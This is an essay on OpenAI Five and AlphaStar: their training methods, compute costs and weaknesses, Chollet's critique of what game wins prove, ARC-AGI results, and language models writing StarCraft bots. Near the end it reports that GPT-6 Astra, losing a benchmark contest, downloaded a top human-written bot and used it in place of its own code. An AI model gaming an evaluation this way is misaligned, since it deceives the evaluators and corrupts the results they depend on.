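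StarCraft strategies are hard to discover by trial and error. A program that fights well with ground units will get worse at first if it tries aircraft, because aircraft only help after a long series of correct steps. DeepMind therefore kept using the human games after imitation had ended. It penalised AlphaStar for drifting too far from the imitation network, and in some games rewarded it for following a build order taken from a human replay. In a smaller experiment, with one race and one map, an agent that used human data in all these ways reached a rating of 1,540. An agent trained without human data reached 149, well below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" bot.

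Another weakness of plain self-play is that each version of a program can beat its predecessor without the program getting better overall. In rock-paper-scissors, if a program always plays rock, its successor learns to play paper, the next learns scissors, and the one after that returns to rock. StarCraft has similar cycles. An early attack can beat a player who spends everything on the economy, a solid defence can beat the early attack, and a player focused on the economy can outgrow the defender.

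DeepMind's solution was the league, in which twelve agents trained for 44 days and regularly added frozen copies of themselves as opponents, almost 900 in all. Three main agents, one for each race, became the final AlphaStar. At least 35% of their games were self-play, and half were against frozen opponents from the whole league. Each frozen opponent was chosen with a probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is the main agent's chance of winning and p is a constant, so an opponent that the agent always beats (x = 1) is never chosen. Most of the remaining games were against opponents that the agent had forgotten how to beat.

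The other nine agents were exploiters. Three trained against the current main agents to find their weaknesses, and six trained against the whole league to find strategies that none of its players could handle. An exploiter needed only one trick that worked, which the main agents then had to learn to stop. OpenAI had carried one network through ten months of changes, whereas DeepMind (2019) started its final league only from imitation agents and ran it automatically.

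Smaller experiments showed the league's benefits. Plain self-play produced an agent rated 1,519, almost the same as the 1,540 reached by mixing self-play with games against old opponents. But on average over training, the self-play agent won only 46% of games against whichever past version was hardest for it to beat, compared with 71% for the agent trained on the mixture. Adding the exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

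### What the training cost

By the time it beat OG, OpenAI Five had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of computation, or about 6.7 × 10^22 operations. This figure covers only adjusting the network, which accounted for roughly 30% of the money spent on computing. Running the network during the training games and running the games themselves each cost about the same amount.

OpenAI estimated that the program had played for about 45,000 years, or 394 million hours, which is about 39,000 times as much as a professional who has practised for 10,000 hours. This comparison somewhat overstates how efficiently humans learn the game, because people already know what a map, a weapon and a teammate are before they first play, while the network had to learn everything from the game. Even so, the gap is very large, and Berner and colleagues acknowledge that their methods used data inefficiently. Using each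 piece of data two or three times, instead of once, halved the speed of learning.

OpenAI Five needed some of its training compute because OpenAI kept changing the system during training. After the match, OpenAI trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game and the network. Rerun needed 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of what OpenAI Five had used, and beat the final OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games. Surgery had saved time but left the program weaker than a fresh start would have. Rerun's figure still understates the compute needed to master Dota 2 from nothing, because OpenAI had used the first run to work out what to build. The training setup also had to change for Rerun, because one powerful item, which a hero drops on dying, made its agents worse until OpenAI banned it.

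Vinyals and colleagues report AlphaStar's training compute in hardware and days rather than operations. Each of the twelve agents trained for 44 days on 32 third-generation TPUs, Google's AI processors, or 12 × 32 × 44 = 16,896 TPU-days in total. Google advertised a peak of 420 trillion operations a second for a TPU device of this type, so the twelve agents together can't have used more than about 6 × 10^23 operations, and must have used fewer because processors rarely run at their peak. Each agent also had 16,000 games running at once, which adds up to about 1,900 years of play per agent if the games ran at about normal speed.

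These projects were very large for 2019, but not for 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained most of its 2026 releases with under 10^26 operations. A model at that limit would have used about 1,500 times as much computation as the published figure for OpenAI Five, and at least 160 times as much as AlphaStar's league. The ratio for OpenAI Five would still be about 500 if its figure were tripled to allow for the computation used to play the games. Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, as the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out, and the releases not covered by "most" may have used more computation.

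Training a program to play some games well has become cheap. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that cost a few thousand dollars and is far better than the best humans at Stratego, a board wargame with hidden pieces. Much more expensive efforts had failed at the game. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka and Schmid) describes a program that ranked first among more than 5,000 players of a simple online strategy game. It did so without imitation, a league like AlphaStar's or shaped rewards like OpenAI's. It also beat the game's top two humans 199–70, according to the project's own page, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*. But it still needed 260 billion steps of training, and the game's rules take only a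 minute to learn, so the result doesn't show whether StarCraft requires human examples.

*Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop* (Voss, 2026), a report from October 2026, described an agent trained on a single desktop computer and contrasted the project with AlphaStar and its data centres. The report traces to an 18 October Reddit post by a user called ToraxXx, whose agent won 90% of its games against the "insane" opponent built into Warcraft III, an older Blizzard strategy game. That opponent sees the whole map and collects twice the normal income, so the result is impressive for a hobbyist. But the agent didn't play professionals, and it had practised against the same built-in opponent, whose income the training system adjusted to keep games even. AlphaStar's imitation agents nearly always beat StarCraft II's "elite" bot and were still far below Grandmaster level. The Warcraft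 result shows that one person can now train a competent agent at home, but not how much computing power a professional-level agent would need.

### Could people learn to beat OpenAI Five?

OpenAI Five played thousands of people in OpenAI Five Arena, a public event from 18 to 21 April 2019, and won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. This was a broader test than a match against champions, in which a program plays a few people for an hour or two.

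Berner and colleagues counted a game as a win whenever the humans abandoned it, which accounted for 3,140 of the wins. Some people left right after the draft. Excluding the abandoned games hardly changes the win rate, which falls from 99.4% to 99.0% (4,075 of 4,117). The 99.4% is a share of games, although Berner and colleagues in one place describe it as a share of human players. Of the 3,193 teams that took part, 29 won at least once.

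The best-known way to beat OpenAI Five was split-pushing, in which a team avoids group fights and sends heroes to attack buildings in different parts of the map. OpenAI Five was most dangerous when its heroes fought as a group, but they had to separate to defend several places at once. Berner and colleagues had seen a related weakness early in training, when the program put group fights ahead of gathering resources and fell far behind opponents who avoided fights. It later learned to gather resources when it was losing, but group fights remained central to its play.

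Chollet wrote that players who weren't champions found strategies to beat OpenAI Five reliably within days. He is right about the timing, and one team won ten games, though whether it won reliably depends on how many it lost. "Reliably" is harder to defend for the other 28 successful teams, which shared 32 wins, so at most four of them can have won more than once. Chollet's sentence suggests that the public had worked out how to beat the program, but more than 99% of teams never beat it.

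He was right, though, on the narrower point that OpenAI Five's network didn't adapt to a particular opponent between games. A team that found a weakness could exploit it again, whereas a human team would start looking for an answer after the second or third defeat. The event lasted only four days. With a few more weeks, players could have copied and practised the tactics that worked, and OpenAI Five's win rate might have fallen a good deal.

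### What MaNa and the public ladder revealed about AlphaStar

MaNa's live win in January 2019 depended on a weakness of this kind. He loaded a few units into a Warp Prism, a flying transport, and dropped them into AlphaStar's base. AlphaStar pulled back its whole army to deal with them. MaNa flew his units out, waited for the army to leave, and came back. A good human player would soon have left some defenders at home or found a way to shoot down the transport, but AlphaStar kept marching its army back and forth. This gave MaNa time to build a stronger army, which he used to win the game.

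This was a single game against an early prototype, so it can't show how often such a trick would have worked, but AlphaStar did repeat a failed response during it. AlphaStar's earlier 5–0 win over MaNa could easily have hidden the problem, since he faced a different agent in each game.

Later that year, DeepMind tested AlphaStar on the public ladder, Blizzard's system of ranked matches, which gave much better evidence of its strength. The final Protoss agent won 25 of its 30 games, and the Terran and Zerg agents won 18 of 30 each. The ratings are more informative than the wins because Blizzard matches players of similar skill. Protoss was rated 6,275, Terran 6,048 and Zerg 5,835. Vinyals and colleagues report an average rating of 6,336 for TLO, whom the first AlphaStar had beaten 5–0. By their formula, a player's chance of winning is Φ(d/568), where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's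 and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This would give the Protoss agent about a 46% chance against TLO and the Zerg agent about 19%. On these ratings, AlphaStar was roughly as good as a professional with its best race and clearly worse with the others, rather than superhuman, as Voss calls it.

The ladder reveals less about robustness. In the final test, DeepMind spread AlphaStar's games over several anonymous accounts to help it avoid detection, so opponents had little chance to study it and try again. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions don't directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar in repeated play. They did test the main agents against 17 strategies that the league hadn't trained on, such as early attacks with flying units, and the agents handled more of them as training went on. But DeepMind chose those strategies in advance and had other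 programs carry them out. Unlike OpenAI with OpenAI Five, it never gave the public several days to look for AlphaStar's weaknesses.

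## Did the skill or the methods carry over to anything else?

Chollet's objection to the matches concerns what anyone can infer from a win, so it would stand even if the rules had been perfectly fair. People must learn chess to play it well, and the abilities they use would also help them learn many other things, so we can reasonably infer that a strong human player is intelligent. A machine may have reached the same level in some other way, in which case the inference fails.

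Chollet described two ways to raise a program's skill at one task without making it better at handling anything unfamiliar. Engineers can build in knowledge of the task, as IBM did with Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, or they can give the program unlimited practice. He concluded that winning a game the developers knew in advance isn't evidence of general ability. He also made the stronger claim that building such programs teaches researchers nothing about how to achieve that ability.

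Chollet used chess as a precedent. In 1973 Allen Newell, a psychologist and computer scientist, wrote that chess involves planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Chollet agreed that this is true when people play. But Deep Blue won by using shortcuts that have little to do with human thinking, and building it taught researchers little beyond how to build a chess program.

To show how far practice alone can go, Chollet imagined a program that is little more than a lookup table. It stores a vast number of situations, each with a good action. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and takes that action. The program can handle small differences, but its rule for judging similarity limits how large they can be, and more data doesn't change the rule. Chollet argued that the program could still master any video game if it had unlimited examples.

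OpenAI Five must have applied what it learned in one match-up of heroes to others, because its 394 million hours of play amount to about 525 million games of 45 minutes, or a little over 100 for each of the 4.9 million possible match-ups. Chollet would call this local generalisation, the ability to handle new cases of a familiar kind, and he thought the neural networks of 2019 were capable of nothing broader. OpenAI had trouble adding heroes, which fits his view, although the company never established the cause.

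Chollet proposed to define intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His full formula averages over many tasks, but at its centre is the ratio

GD / (P + E).

GD is generalisation difficulty, or how much the task demands beyond what the training situations reveal. P is the relevant knowledge the system started with, and E is the relevant experience it gained. Two programs could play Dota 2 equally well and score very differently if one had needed 1,000 hours of practice and the other 45,000 years. The formula is more useful as a guide than for measurement, because its quantities are defined by the length of the shortest program that can do a given task, and no general procedure can find that length.

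The laboratories' best answer is that they claimed progress in general methods and never said their programs were generally intelligent. In a tweet the day after the OG match, Brockman compared OpenAI Five to an insect, which acts on ingrained instincts and "can't quickly adapt to pick up new skills" (reproduced in Packt Hub, 2019). Altman said that OpenAI was not there to beat video games but to "uncover secrets along the path" to AGI.

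In his comparison, Brockman accepts Chollet's main conclusion but not his stronger claim. The lookup table shows why a win doesn't prove generality, but not that the methods behind the win are useless elsewhere. To judge that, we have to look at what researchers later did with them. In 2019 Chollet wrote that AlphaGo and AlphaZero had not been applied outside board games. Three years later DeepMind adapted AlphaZero into AlphaTensor, which found faster ways to multiply matrices.

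### Where Chollet's own test stands

Chollet's paper also introduced a set of puzzles that require the solver to work out a rule from a few examples. The set grew into the ARC-AGI series, which the ARC Prize Foundation runs. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge, and the foundation withholds some of them from developers, so built-in expertise and practice should help much less than they do in Dota 2.

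Scores on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the benchmark, rose quickly in 2026. The best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified in its 2025 review scored 37.6%, and the winner of that year's competition scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25%, in results the foundation released on 4 December, and that three other teams passed 85%.

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, is closer to a video game. The player receives a grid of coloured squares and a set of permitted actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a program takes on each level with the number taken by people new to the game (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). On games withheld from the public, the best verified score by a leading model was 0.51% in March and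 7.78% in July.

In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, or 99.9% when the software around it preserved its reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. By December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led under the standard conditions with 81.2%, and GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with preserved reasoning. Faisal reports that the foundation plans a fourth version of the benchmark for early 2027 to test whether programs can invent new ideas.

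The models learned unfamiliar games in about as many moves as people need, which is the kind of evidence Chollet found missing from the Dota 2 match. But this covers only part of his definition, because the score counts actions within a game and leaves out the huge amount of text and practice that went into the model beforehand, all of which could add to P + E.

Not everyone would accept even a perfect score as proof of AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that some definitions of AGI measure how well a system performs and others how efficiently it learns, so the same system can meet one and fail another. This explains part of the disagreement over OpenAI Five. Beating world champions is a small piece of evidence for AGI under a performance-based definition and almost none under Chollet's, which is based on learning efficiency.

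### Did the trained programs do anything else?

The laboratories' papers on OpenAI Five and AlphaStar report no attempt to have either program play another game or do another task. Neither could have done so without being rebuilt, because its inputs and outputs were specific to its game. OpenAI Five could not take a chess position as input, for instance, and AlphaStar even needed a different network to play Zerg than to play Terran.

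OpenAI Five did have one ability it had never practised, which was playing on a team with humans. During training, copies of the network had always controlled all five heroes on a team. At the April 2019 event, two human players joined three of the program's heroes on each side. OpenAI had considered a mixed match for The International the year before, but wrongly assumed that it would need special training. Sheever, a Dota 2 broadcaster who took part, said that the hero playing alongside her "gave his life for me at some point".

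OpenAI described its Dota 2 program's ability to play alongside human teammates as zero-shot transfer, which means success at a task without any training on it. But the task was only slightly new. The map, the heroes and the goal were the same, and each copy of the network already controlled a single hero, so it could keep playing its own hero while a person played another. The new difficulty was a teammate who made choices the network would not have made. OpenAI reported that its testers felt supported and learned from the program, but its announcement gave no win rate for mixed teams, so it doesn't show how well the program cooperated.

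### Where the methods went

The clearest reuse of the Dota 2 work was in controlling a robotic hand. OpenAI had built a system called Rapid to run its learning algorithm, PPO, on a very large scale. It used the same system to train a network to turn a block in the fingers of a human-like hand. The network was trained entirely in simulation and then controlled a real hand. OpenAI announced this in July 2018, a month after it introduced OpenAI Five.

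The robot hand's network started from scratch, so it inherited no skill from Dota 2, but the software carried over directly. This partly meets OpenAI's promise to measure the project by "real-world tasks". OpenAI conceded that the amount of practice its methods needed could be impractical outside a game or simulation, but it cited the hand to show that a simulator can sometimes supply the practice for a physical task. This only works if the simulator is good enough. For driving, Chollet cited work in which even 30 million training situations were too few for a network to learn from examples alone.

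PPO spread much further. In 2022, OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT and ChatGPT from human feedback. People ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second network to predict their rankings. PPO then adjusted the language model to produce answers that the second network scored highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

These language models were trained with PPO, an algorithm OpenAI would have had without OpenAI Five. The company's researchers published it in July 2017, after testing it on simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI Five provided evidence that PPO kept working at a far larger scale, and gave the company's engineers practice in running it at that scale.

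OpenAI's penalty for drifting, which it used with language models, also resembles the one that kept AlphaStar close to human play. But OpenAI described its penalty in September 2019, six weeks before DeepMind's *Nature* paper appeared, so it can't have taken the idea from that paper.

In 2020, researchers at the Chinese company Tencent adapted AlphaStar's league training for TStarBot-X, another StarCraft II program. Outside games, the evidence that the methods carried over is mostly resemblance. In 2022, DeepMind researchers used one language model to write prompts that provoked another into offensive replies, much as an exploiter in the league looks for a main agent's weaknesses. DeepMind had hoped AlphaStar would encourage this sort of safety work, but researchers were already training networks against each other before AlphaStar, so the similarity doesn't show that the 2022 work drew on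 it.

DeepMind's hopes for weather forecasting were met, but with a different method from AlphaStar's. GraphCast, the forecasting model DeepMind published in 2023, learned from about four decades of past weather by predicting what would come next, without opponents or a league. In language, methods at first carried over in the other direction, as AlphaStar's network included a transformer, a design that Google researchers had introduced for translation in 2017.

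Some of the researchers also moved on to general models. Vinyals became a technical lead of Gemini, Google's family of general models. Jakub Pachocki, who had led research on OpenAI Five, later led the development of GPT-4 and became OpenAI's chief scientist in 2024. Both had experience with very large training runs, which is useful whatever the model is learning. Their careers don't show how much that experience contributed to the later models, though.

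### The lesson about scale

OpenAI chose Dota 2 because it expected existing methods to fail and hoped the attempt would force it to invent better ones. One candidate was hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to set intermediate goals as well as reach them. In April 2019 OpenAI reported that, to its surprise, "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale". It attributed its win over OG, after two losses in August 2018, to eight times as much training computation. The April version won 99.9% of its games against the August version.

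OpenAI acknowledged that this figure overstates the gain, because the two versions played on the latest release of Dota 2 but the August version had trained on an older one. The program also changed during the run, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of computation. Rerun later succeeded with far less computation, which shows how much a settled design helped. Scale made hierarchical learning unnecessary for winning, but OpenAI still used shaped rewards and the "team spirit" setting, and AlphaStar relied on human examples and the league.

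It is harder to establish how much this lesson influenced OpenAI's language models. Brockman testified in 2026 that the win over Dendi had convinced everyone at OpenAI of the importance of computing power, which is good evidence that it affected the company's strategy. But OpenAI published its first GPT language model in June 2018, the same month it introduced OpenAI Five, and followed it in February 2019, before the OG match, with GPT-2, which was more than ten times larger. Its language researchers were already learning from their own results that bigger models did better, so Dota 2 probably strengthened a belief that OpenAI had other reasons to hold.

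Some doubted that much could be learned about AGI from the result. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, wrote on the day of the OG match that a bounded game that a system can practise on such a scale is "quite different from acting out in the world". Chollet objected more fundamentally that if extra data improves a program only at the task it trains on, scaling up produces better specialists but never a generalist.

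The ARC-AGI-3 results count against the strongest version of this view, because the language models that now learn unfamiliar games quickly were trained at very large scale. But the results don't show that scale was enough. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games. Zeng and colleagues raised this to 95.35% without changing the model, by having it write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan.

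### General models return to StarCraft

In 2026 several projects tested language models on real-time strategy games, mostly by having them write programs to play the games. In LLM Skirmish, an early example, models wrote JavaScript to fight one-on-one battles in a game built for programmers. Claude Opus 4.5 came first, with 85 wins in 100 games.

StarSkirmish, a benchmark by Kai McPheeters, uses StarCraft: Brood War, the expanded version of the original game. Each model has an hour to write a Protoss bot in C++, starting from a skeleton that only gathers minerals. The model can play practice games against existing bots, read reports on them and revise its code. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 effectively tied for first place in the September edition (McPheeters, 2026, *StarSkirmish Bench*).

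On 2 October, GPT-6 Astra was losing to human-written bots in a streamed contest when it downloaded Stardust, one of the best of those bots, and used it in place of its own. Kotzer (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat*, reports that McPheeters restored the model's earlier code and let it continue.

In the next edition, on 15 October, the models had no internet access. Each wrote five bots in separate one-hour runs, and every bot played 18 games against each of 13 opponents. McPheeters (2026) reports in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* that GPT-6 Astra came first and GPT-6.1 Sol second. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 followed, each winning between 37% and 39% of its games. GPT-6 Astra won only 7% of its games against the three strongest human-written bots.

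StarSkirmish measures how well a model can program and experiment in an hour, which is a different skill from playing StarCraft. The models never control the units themselves, so reflexes and aim don't affect their scores. The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the strongest opponents, although Claude Fable 5.1 did well while practising almost entirely against weaker ones.

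AlphaStar learned only StarCraft II. GPT-6 Astra can write a passable bot for the original StarCraft in an hour and can also solve ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar puzzles. Its bots, however, are far weaker than the best human-written ones. McPheeters cautions that even this comparison overstates the models' ability, because StarSkirmish uses only three two-player maps and real bot tournaments are much harder.
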